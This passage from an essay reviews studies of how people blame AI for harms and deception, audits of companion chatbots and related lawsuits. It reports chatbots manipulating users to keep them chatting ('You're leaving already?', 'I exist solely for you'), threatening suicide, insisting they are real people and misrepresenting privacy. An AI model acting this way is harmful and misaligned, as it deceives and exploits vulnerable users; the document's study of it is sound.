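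Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some fault in at least one. They did so mostly in the two stories where the company had also helped cause the harm. In those stories, the system received some fault in nearly 40% of judgements, compared with 16% and 10% in the other two. The stories differ in other ways too, but jurors don't seem to have blamed the machine because they could find no company to blame.

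The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. Two jurors had both first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. One moved the system's whole 15% to the company. The other lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

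In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system (73%), the victim or the user was given some of its share when it was removed. Much of this increase comes from rescaling. If a juror drops the system and scales the other shares up to 100%, everyone's share rises, and the victim in the example goes from 10% to about 12%. But in 26 of the 95 judgements where this calculation was possible (27%), the victim or the user received more than rescaling would explain. Some jurors may simply have changed their minds, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the system still on the list. Still, the result should worry Ana, who is both the user and the victim, because some jurors who blame Sam may blame her instead if they learn that they can't blame Sam.

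Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one didn't require blaming another less. In their first story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it chooses to do so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty British and American participants gave the system an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. In a second experiment, with about 160 people, some read a version in which the user had ordered the hacking. Those participants gave the user 87 and the system 47.

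They also swapped the roles. A human who hacked the accounts on an AI system's orders was given a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for a system that did so on a human's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the system as less able to refuse. Sam was also following an instruction when it declared its love, though the instruction came from the company, not a user. If the pattern carries over, people who knew about the persona instruction would put most of the blame on whoever wrote it.

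In a further experiment, the story included a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants held the developer strongly responsible for causing the loss and blamed the user less than before, but their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. So people can blame both Sam and its makers, and blaming one reduces the blame given to the other mainly when a form requires the shares to add up to 100%.

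Whom people blame also depends on what they notice. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes reactions to chatbot conversations containing "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate the user. When a chatbot simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When the chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Participants who missed a manipulative pattern, or thought it normal, were more likely to blame the model or even users. Ana had never seen Sam's persona instruction or heard of a filter that selects replies, so it isn't surprising that she blamed Sam.

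### From a rigged scavenger hunt to a lying receptionist

Work on this question began with robots. In the 2012 paper *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 students each spend 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. It chatted with them, complimented them and then judged a scavenger hunt in which they could win $20 by finding seven items in two minutes. Robovie told every student they had failed, however many items they had found. According to Time, when students objected, it gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

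Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students said it was at least partly to blame. On average, they held it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine. The students had dealt with a real machine that had been friendly to them and then cost them $20. This makes the experiment more like Ana's case than most later ones, although she lost a year rather than a small sum of money.

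The students who called Robovie a liar chose the word themselves, whereas Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, asked participants directly whether a robot had lied. His 333 American participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks that the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. Ken tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that Ken was "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". When asked "Did Ken lie?", 92% of each group said yes. Participants also blamed the human and the robot almost equally on a scale from 1 to 7.

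In another version the manager had just gone out, so what Ken said was true by accident. Most participants still called it a lie (75% for the human and 64% for the robot, a difference small enough to be due to chance). Fewer than 20% thought Ken had deceived the guest in this version, but in every version about three quarters or more thought he had intended to. Kneer concludes that people apply the ordinary concept of lying to robots as they do to humans, and that the intention to deceive is what matters to them.

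This is weaker evidence against the sceptic than it seems. In the story, Ken "knows" one thing and "thinks" another, so the participants were judging a robot that had beliefs. The result shows that people will call a robot a liar if it has the beliefs and intentions of a human liar. A mere artefact has neither, so the people who called Ken a liar might well say that Sam never lied to Ana. If they based their judgement on intention, they even agree with part of the sceptic's argument.

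### A robot that says it will be sore tomorrow

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested something closer to Sam's messages. They wrote a story for each of Danaher's three kinds of deception and had each of their 498 participants read one. In the story about a superficial state, a robot that is "unable to have feelings" works in a home goods shop. While helping a colleague carry a couch, it says it will be really sore tomorrow, and she tells it to stop and finds another worker to help.

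| | External state | Hidden state | Superficial state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the robot does | Tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | Secretly films a guest while cleaning a rented house | Claims to feel pain |
| Participants who called this deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62 | 78 | 60 |
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 23 | −75 | −39 |
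| Participants who named no other deceiver | 79% | 20% | 75% |

Most readers of the shop story thought that a robot without feelings could deceive people about having them. Only 22% said its behaviour was not deceptive, and the rest were unsure. Danaher argues that this kind of behaviour usually isn't deception. Because philosophers disagree on this question, Rosero and colleagues had predicted more "not sure" answers for this story than for the other two, but the proportions were similar.

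The disapproval is harder to interpret, because the robot's complaint also made another person do its work. Participants might have minded less if it had only told a colleague that it had missed her. When Rosero and colleagues asked how the behaviour could be justified, 44 participants suggested that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers, and 38 said that nothing could justify it. The study used only one story for each kind of deception, so we can't tell how much of any difference comes from the kind of deception and how much from the plot.

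Rosero and colleagues asked participants whether anyone besides the robot had engaged in deception, not whom they blamed. For the secret filming, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the house and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. For the claims of pain, 21 named the programmer or creator, and most named nobody. In the shop story, researchers brought in the robot to study relationships at work, and its topics of conversation were the ones most likely to create strong bonds, but just one participant named the researchers as deceivers. A landlord who films guests has an obvious motive, but people seem to overlook those who benefit from a machine's feigned feelings, even when the story mentions them. They may overlook Ana's company in the same way.

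### Wanting to punish something that can't be punished

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans stories in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war. Participants rated how much the culprit deserved punishment and how aware it was of what it had done, on a four-point scale that apparently ran from 0 to 3.

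On average, people gave the machines 1.42 for punishment and 0.54 for awareness, compared with 2.41 and 1.92 for the humans. They therefore wanted to punish machines a fair amount while believing that they scarcely knew what they were doing. They also doubted that the punishment would work, rating it −0.75 as a deterrent and −0.89 as retribution on a five-point scale with zero in the middle. They were even less willing to let machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine could never pay damages. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to represent the population, gave similar results.

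These averages hide considerable disagreement. Many participants wanted no punishment for the machines, and those who expected punishment to deter future offences tended to want more of it. Lima and colleagues nevertheless report that most participants wanted some punishment while judging it neither feasible nor effective. They considered whether their questions had produced this contradiction, but argue that, if anything, people who had asked for punishment should then have called it workable to be consistent.

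Participants thought that machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55), but those who thought so were no keener on punishment than the others. This counts against the explanation that by "punish" people meant something like "correct". Lima and colleagues mention another possibility, that punishing a machine might teach people that the act was wrong.

Wanting to punish something is different from thinking that it deserves blame. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of a robot that admitted its wrongdoing, in a paper titled *People may punish, but not blame robots*. Ana might delete Sam in a rage and still say, if asked, that a program can't deserve anything.

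### Literal blame, loose talk and leading questions

When people say a machine lied or is to blame, they may mean exactly what they would mean about a person. They may also be speaking loosely, like a driver who says the satnav wants her to turn left. Or they may be giving an answer they would never have thought of if a researcher hadn't listed the machine as an option.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, examined whether people mean it literally when they say a machine did wrong. The 513 participants read about Jarvis, who spread a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, Jarvis either knew or didn't know about the pollution, and either many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever Jarvis was, and their judgments depended most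 on whether Jarvis knew.

They then rated four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew the water would be polluted, that Jarvis "knew" it, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people credited robots with knowledge only figuratively, they should have preferred the statement with quotation marks or the one about information when Jarvis was a robot. They showed no such preference. Stuart and Kneer infer that people ascribe knowledge to robots quite literally.

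The test is clever but not very demanding. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so a participant could agree with all four statements without choosing between them. And where the story said "Jarvis knows this", participants could not deny it without contradicting the story. A more revealing test would make participants choose between "the robot really knew" and "it's only convenient to talk as if it knew".

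Another of their results suggests that some of the blame is not wholly serious. The robot received less blame when people fell ill than when the rain prevented the harm, and when people fell ill it also received less blame than the human or the company did. Stuart and Kneer had not expected this and leave the explanation open, but they suggest as one possibility that people look for a responsible human once somebody has really suffered. People may be willing to blame a robot only when little depends on whom they blame.

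Recent studies also show that people hold machines responsible while attributing little mind to them. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people to rate 26 AI systems and other entities. On average, participants rated the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for abilities such as planning and acting, and gave them low ratings for feeling. Yet they considered a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, two thirds of the jurors gave the AI systems they used every day the lowest possible rating on both questions about pleasure and pain. The jurors' blame for the AI system was at most weakly related to how much of a mind they saw in such systems.

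Either these people reject the conditions that philosophers set for blame, or they mean something weaker by "blame". A percentage of fault can't show which, but the jurors' explanations suggest that both happen. One gave 65% of the fault to the system that had deleted the data, because it acted "without checking with anyone first", which is how one would criticise a careless employee. Another also found it at fault, but added that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to", which sounds more like identifying the part that failed.

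The form of a question can also make participants appear to assign more blame than they intend. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one scenario, someone deliberately uses an AI system to run a misinformation campaign, and a participant who holds only that person responsible must still rank either the developer or the software second. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, which drew on a survey of 220 people and 12 further interviews, found that the "deceptive" information people most often encountered in ChatGPT's answers was over-simplified or outdated. The researchers supplied the word "deceptive", and many users might otherwise have called these mistakes.

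Robovie may have prompted the students to hold it responsible. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists "Claiming Responsibility" as part of what the robot did when it refused to award the prize, so the students had heard it claim responsibility before anyone asked them how responsible it was.

But leading questions can't explain everything. The students who called Robovie a liar did so in the middle of an argument, before anyone had interviewed them. Nearly two thirds of the jurors gave the AI system no fault in either case even though it was on their list, so listing it didn't force anyone to blame it. People also make distinctions that no scale requires. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company as possible culprits. One thought that inventing a whole article was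 different from mixing up a time zone.

### What a majority can decide

What people mean matters little to a company predicting whether its customers will feel cheated, or to a lawyer predicting how a jury will divide the fault. They need to know what people will say and do. Vignettes are an imperfect guide even to that, because someone who spends five minutes reading about an invented receptionist has nothing at stake. But vignettes can reveal risks that an argument about concepts would miss. Like Véliz, Kneer warns that people who blame robots may be too lenient with the humans behind them. Victims may also be worse off, since some jurors moved a machine's fault to its victim.

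Surveys can also help show what words mean. If nearly everyone refused to call a statement a lie once they learned that the speaker had no beliefs, a philosopher who called it one would be using a private definition. The answers about Ken and the shop robot fit a strict use of "lie" and a looser use of "deceptive", roughly in line with the traditional definition of lying and the functional account of deception. But the two studies used different stories and questions, so they are only weak evidence of this difference.

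Stuart and Kneer grant that people may be mistaken about machines, but they describe blame as a social phenomenon and say that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. They argue that if enough people blame machines, the practice will acquire moral and legal significance. That is plausible for the law, which can change its rules about who pays. But it wouldn't show that Sam wronged Ana, since reading a paragraph about a robot gives people no special knowledge of whether Sam could understand her claim.

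A study designed for Ana's case would describe a year with a companion chatbot without saying whether it had beliefs or feelings. Before seeing any list or scale, participants would write down who, if anyone, had wronged Ana. Some would then read the persona instruction and the company's test results, and answer again. If they now blamed the company instead of Sam, their first answers would have reflected what they didn't know about the company more than any settled view about machines.

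## What companion chatbots do, and what their users report

Participants in these experiments judged invented machines, but other researchers have tested what real companion chatbots write, or collected what attached users say in interviews, forums and chat logs. Almost all of this work describes users in distress, and there is little reason to doubt their distress. But Ana could grieve for Sam even if nobody had misled her. To assess her complaint, we also need to know whether companion chatbots make false claims about themselves, and whether those claims persist because they keep people using the app.

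### What happens when a user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative.

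The shares of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The figure in the abstract of one draft is 43%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies.

De Freitas and colleagues built a chatbot, Jessie, to find out whether such replies work. In their main experiment, 1,161 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could then leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes.

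| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.2 | 16 |
| Something to miss: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 |
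| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, though the most effective kept them for only about a minute and a half. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving.

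The audit shows that these replies were common in 2025, but the label "manipulative" covers replies as mild as "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say to a guest. On several of the apps, users create the characters themselves, so a possessive reply may come from a character that somebody wrote to be possessive.

### Whether false affection keeps people talking

De Freitas and colleagues' experiment bears on whether Sam's "I missed you" is functionally deceptive, because it compares replies that claim feelings with replies that don't. Of the five replies, "I exist solely for you" claims the most feeling, and it kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. About one in five of those who wrote back objected, and one replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

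The most effective reply doesn't mention feelings. It made people curious, which explained part of its effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies, because people stayed to argue. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of them. So Ana may have had reasons to keep talking besides believing that Sam missed her and enjoying its messages. She may have wanted to hear the end of a story, or thought it rude to leave.

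A companion chatbot's offer of "one more thing" can mislead users into thinking it already has something to say. A person who says this normally has something in mind, but a language model usually hasn't composed anything until the user answers. If an app kept the line because users wrongly believed the companion was holding something back, the line would be a good example of functional deception.

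The result for guilt may not apply to Ana, because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and the researchers expected guilt to matter more in close relationships. In a further experiment, the offer of "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, but that doesn't show how well it would work after a year.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open why the apps write such replies, mentioning optimisation, developers' instructions and side effects of training as possible causes. Irvine and colleagues tested their filter, which selected replies likely to prolong conversations, on Chai. If such filters were the main source of clinging farewells, we would expect many of these farewells on Chai, but it had the fewest of the five apps. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the filter dates from 2023, the other companies may also tune for engagement, and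 the researchers who compared the apps reached Chai through an automated interface instead of the ordinary app.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a single farewell exchange on a fictional company's app. Replies expressing neglect or restraint made them more inclined to stop using the app and to say that the company deserved to be sued, but the offer of "one more thing" did neither. A company that removed only what customers complained about would therefore keep that offer, the most effective tactic. Users may be able to protect themselves. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

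The questions about leaving and suing were about the company, so we can't tell from the answers whom people would have accused unprompted. But some participants in the experiment with Jessie later complained about the chatbot on Reddit, calling it "clingy" or "possessive", and several compared it to people they had known.

### Sixteen young adults and their companions

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people whose romantic relationships with AI companions began when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him or was only using him. Another companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up. A third "blocked" the user whenever they quarrelled, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back and had to pay for more.

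Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface features that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. The quarrel that ends in a payment would count even if the woman knew that her boyfriend was software and had no feelings to hurt. She could complain of manipulation, as Ana could if Sam pleaded with her every night, but she would need separate evidence of deception.

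They also write that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". They didn't study the companies' instructions or tests, so they infer this from the companions' behaviour, which could have other causes. For example, the companion that threatened suicide was a character a user had created, based on a mentally ill character in a book. At least five participants were in love with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, which nobody sells as a romantic partner. One of these assistants told its user that its existence was "simply the truth". The quarrels that led to payment are better evidence of a commercial motive, because the company set the message limit and profited from it, but the limit may have applied to friendly conversations too.

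The participants differed in what they believed. One asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she told the interviewers, "So I think he probably really did love me." If the companion was only an artefact, she had drawn a false conclusion from a false statement, which makes her the closest real counterpart to Ana. We can't tell from an interview whether she was partly deceiving herself. Two others had feelings that didn't depend on such a belief. A woman who was lonely on a trip sent her companion a photo, and he recommended a nearby restaurant, saying he had eaten there on a business trip. She knew he had invented the business trip but still felt less alone. A man said of his companion that they both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists".

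Participants mostly complained about the companion, much as people complain about a partner. The woman whose companion doubted her love also accused him of jealousy and called him "completely unreasonable", though she recognised that some of his messages might be the platform's way of getting her to chat. The interviewers asked participants what they would like to say to the company, but the published results don't include the answers. The researchers speak of deception, but no participant says in the published quotations that they had been deceived.

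### Companions that insist they are real

Three academics with no attachment to a companion chatbot were more willing to speak of lying. In *Missing the human in AI* (2026), Monti, Grünloh and Worthington describe how they each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. Their chatbots suggested running a marathon together and sharing cookies. One of the three wrote that Replika kept promising experiences it couldn't share and that, when challenged, it "refuses to label that as lying".

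In an argument with another researcher, the chatbot wrote, "We are a real person in your phone", then conceded that it was a digital being but still claimed to have emotions. The researcher had been telling it all along that it was a bot, yet it added that the researcher might easily mistake it for a person, which the journal calls "gaslighting".

These exchanges matter more to Ana's case than the small number of participants suggests, because they resemble her stepping out of the game to ask Sam whether it feels anything. At least sometimes, Replika stayed in character when asked. We don't know how often this happened, or whether the current version would do the same.

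One of the chatbots also stated that the company was "not involved in the content of my conversation" and could not see personal data. Monti and colleagues found this misleading. A user could reasonably take such a statement as the company's word, as they could a promise from Sam that chats are private.

Monti and colleagues blame the company as well as the chatbot. After one of them chose a "friendly" selfie, Replika sent a blurred "romantic" one that only paying subscribers could see. Another wrote that "they really seem to want my money". Despite knowing how a language model works, the researcher who received the selfie still felt sorry for the chatbot when its messages were confused and apologetic, bought it a pair of jeans, and once kept chatting for half an hour after being called to dinner. The researcher wasn't enjoying that conversation but was curious about what Replika would write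 next.

### When a companion changes

Ana's trouble began with an update. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) studied what Replika users wrote about faults and updates between March 2017 and January 2021, before most companions ran on large language models. They used keywords to select 14,081 records from about 158,000 Reddit posts and comments.

Half of these records contain language of intimacy, such as "I love" or "relationship", and Vidler and Middleweek take this as evidence that users had formed intimate bonds. Their own figures make the case look weaker. The search keywords covered intimacy as well as faults, so many records were in the sample only because they mentioned love or trust. Of the roughly 8,000 records that mention a fault, 976 (about 12%) also contain language of intimacy. "I love" could equally refer to the product, as in "I love this new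 feature".

They also scored the emotional tone of each record from −1 to 1. Records that mentioned both intimacy and a fault were slightly more positive (0.080) than those that mentioned only a fault (0.055). They interpret this difference as love mixed with mourning. But the software scores a text by its words, and "love" is a positive word, so the scoring method alone could have produced the difference.

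Vidler and Middleweek's account of an update in December 2020 is more persuasive. The update erased what companions had learned about their users, and the number of posts tripled. Vidler and Middleweek compare the reaction to bereavement. They quote nobody, to protect users' anonymity, and don't report whom users blamed or whether they felt deceived. The word "scripted" appears 1,378 times, which may be the closest thing to a complaint of deception, since people who recognise a script realise that nobody composed the reply for them. But we can't tell from the count whether they felt cheated or merely bored.

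*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) gives the dates of Replika's best-known change. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, although it had been part of the paid subscription. Companions that used to join in now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

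*AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical paper, says that users felt betrayed by both their Replika and the company. The complaints it quotes are mostly about loss. One user compared the change to being in love with someone who "got a damn lobotomy", which makes the companion a victim of damage done by the company. *Technically Love* quotes other users who described the new restraint as a change in the companion's personality rather than a change of policy. Ana makes the same mistake when she thinks that Sam turned cold.

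This episode may give a distorted picture of what users usually care about. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, erotic role-play was the main topic of less than 8% of the posts about relationships. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Users may, however, avoid discussing sex in public.

Users made a similar protest in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI sold GPT-4o as a general assistant, but many people used it for companionship. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users attached to GPT-4o called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users for a time, then announced in early 2026 that other companies' software would lose access to it that February.

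*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, and 402 of them (27%) expressed attachment to it. Other posts came from people who had built their work around the model. Users quoted in the paper accused OpenAI of removing GPT-4o without notice and taking away their choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. Some also accused GPT-5 of ignoring their emotions. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes comments selected by its author, including one from a user who says that the removal "feels like losing a companion". These users lost something they valued, but they don't say that anyone deceived them about what it was.

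The old and new models had different names, so users could stay loyal to one and resent the other. Ana couldn't do this because Sam kept its name and its memories of her.

The campaign also shows how a warm style might persist without any filter. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests, so users' attachment helped keep it available. But we can't tell from the posts whether the attachment depended on a false belief about GPT-4o, so they aren't evidence of functional deception.

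### Whom users accuse

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 chat transcripts donated by 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, leaving out chats that were purely role-play. In 63% of the transcripts, they found at least one behaviour that could indicate emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. The list of behaviours includes sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a companion, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. They found harm linked to the chatbot in 12 transcripts (10.5%), most often distress or dependency, but don't claim that overreliance caused it.

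Several users reproached their companions directly. One woman told hers that it no longer seemed invested in the relationship and had stopped sending her poems and flowers. Another asked a chatbot for advice about her boyfriend and warned that she would hold it responsible if they broke up badly. A man who had just discovered his wife's affair lost his temper when Replika responded by asking his name. He knew it wasn't human, and demanded that it pretend to be for once. The researchers paraphrased the quotations to protect users' privacy, so we can't draw conclusions from the exact wording.

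Some users also blame themselves for neglecting their companions. The woman who missed the poems felt guilty for not making more time for hers. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a largely speculative study of possible harms, reprints a shortened post by a Replika user who knew that the companion was "a program" but felt "negligent" for having created something whose existence depended on their conversations. Both users think they have neglected someone, and neither feels the regret at being fooled that the projection argument might lead us to expect.

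Whether users accuse the companion or the company seems to depend partly on where researchers look. In a private chat, the companion is the only one there to accuse. People who want OpenAI to reverse a decision address OpenAI. The same person might tell her companion that it has grown distant and then write an angry message to the company. The samples are also self-selected, and people who donate chats, volunteer for interviews or post about their grief may be unusually attached or upset. So we can't use these studies to estimate what proportion of users blame the company.

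Some Replika users have accused the company behind it of deceiving people. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) studied users who had received unwanted sexual messages from the chatbot. Some had wanted help with their mental health and found an app that used romantic or sexual content to sell upgrades. One wrote, "You used sex to sell your app and then denied it". This user objects to what the company said about its product, and would have the same objection if Replika had feelings.

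Users in these studies complain less often that a companion never cared, as Ana says of Sam, than that it has changed. The woman who says her companion is no longer invested and the user who speaks of a lobotomy both assume that the earlier affection was real. If a mere artefact produced it, they may have been misled from the start without realising it. People who still believe they were loved have no reason to say they were deceived, so the scarcity of such complaints is poor evidence that companions don't deceive people.

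## How courts and regulators assign the deception

Ana can't sue Sam. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it can't own money to compensate her with or obey a court order. She would have to sue the company and show that what Sam wrote counts as something the company did. The American parents and state governments who have sued over chatbots allege far worse harms than Ana's, but they have had to show the same thing.

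The simplest approach is to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own, as in the small Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the chatbot was part of its website. The tribunal could take this approach because airlines set their own discounts. When a chatbot tells Ana "I missed you", the statement is harder to treat as the company's, because nobody thinks the company missed her.

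### Misleading people without meaning to

American consumer law has long defined deception more loosely than philosophy traditionally has, so Ana doesn't need to show that the company lied. Under a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose to do. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. If it targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the practice.

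Like Sharkey and Sharkey's account, this test starts from the person deceived, but it excludes some of the cases that made their account too broad. A customer who thinks a polite barista loves him is probably not acting reasonably. Ana could show that her mistake was material, because she would have cancelled after three months if she had known nobody cared. The company would argue that no reasonable adult believes a program's declarations of love. Ana could answer that people still dispute whether AI systems have feelings, and that the company had spent a year encouraging her to think this one did.

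### A product, or somebody's speech

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her main allegations, as summarised by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, were that Character Technologies had used a humanlike, emotionally manipulative chatbot to draw her son into a sexually exploitative relationship, and that it had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. When the companies asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case, she had to assume that the allegations were true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. She therefore made no finding about what the chatbot or the companies had done when she let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025.

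Garcia relied partly on product liability, which can make a company pay for the harm a defective product does even if the company was careful. Courts don't usually count words or ideas as products. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

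According to commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing the content of its replies. Ana could avoid this difficulty if she objected to a filter that selects replies to keep users online, because she could describe that defect without mentioning any particular sentence. But if she objects to the persona instruction, she is objecting to the declarations of love it produces, and those look like expression.

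Liability without fault also faces a more general objection. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that courts see the harm in front of them but not the benefits an AI system brings to everyone else, and so may discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a reason for caution about making companies pay for every bad outcome, but it is less persuasive for a feature such as a false claim to be human, because a chatbot can comfort people without making that claim.

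The companies also invoked the First Amendment's protection of speech. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports Garcia's reply that a chatbot's output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. This resembles the sceptic's intention argument, except that Garcia used it against the company. If nobody meant the chatbot's words, the company can't defend them as an expression of anyone's views, but it may still be liable for them, as it would be for a machine that injured someone.

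Character Technologies had a reason to be vague about who was speaking, since claiming the chatbot's words as its own speech would make it easier for others to sue the company over false ones. It relied instead on users' right to receive those words, which, as the commentary on Eric Goldman's blog points out, allowed it to avoid saying whether it was the publisher. Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

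In a footnote, Conway wrote that the chatbot "is not a 'person'" and that the Bill of Rights therefore doesn't protect it. An appeals court had once used almost the same words about Blackie, a talking cat. Being a legal person is different from being a moral agent, so the footnote doesn't support the sceptic. A newborn baby, for example, is a legal person but can't do wrong. In any case, Garcia hadn't sued the chatbot, and the companies had their own rights to rely on.

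The claim in the case closest to Ana's complaint was brought under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. Garcia alleged that the company had promoted characters that "insist they are real people", and others with labels such as "Therapist". According to the commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, the characters' insistence is editorial content, not marketing, and the labels sound more like gameplay than an offer of licensed therapy. This is a legal version of the comparison with a magic show, and it has the same weakness. Character.AI warned users that everything its characters said was made up, but a character that insists it is real when a teenager asks in earnest contradicts that warning, and he may not know which to believe.

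Conway also allowed a claim that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves through Setzer's subscription fees and personal data. She wasn't ready to say that access to the app was an adequate return for them. Ana's claim for her $90 back would raise the same question. The only dismissal reported in the commentary was of the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway didn't consider the alleged conduct outrageous enough, and any such conduct was aimed at the son, not the mother. That second reason depends on who in particular was wronged, which also concerns philosophers who write about directed duties.

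No jury heard the case. In January 2026, ABC 17 News reported, Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms weren't available at the time. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October, according to Jones. A settlement isn't an admission that the allegations were true, and this one didn't resolve the questions about products and speech beyond Conway's preliminary ruling.

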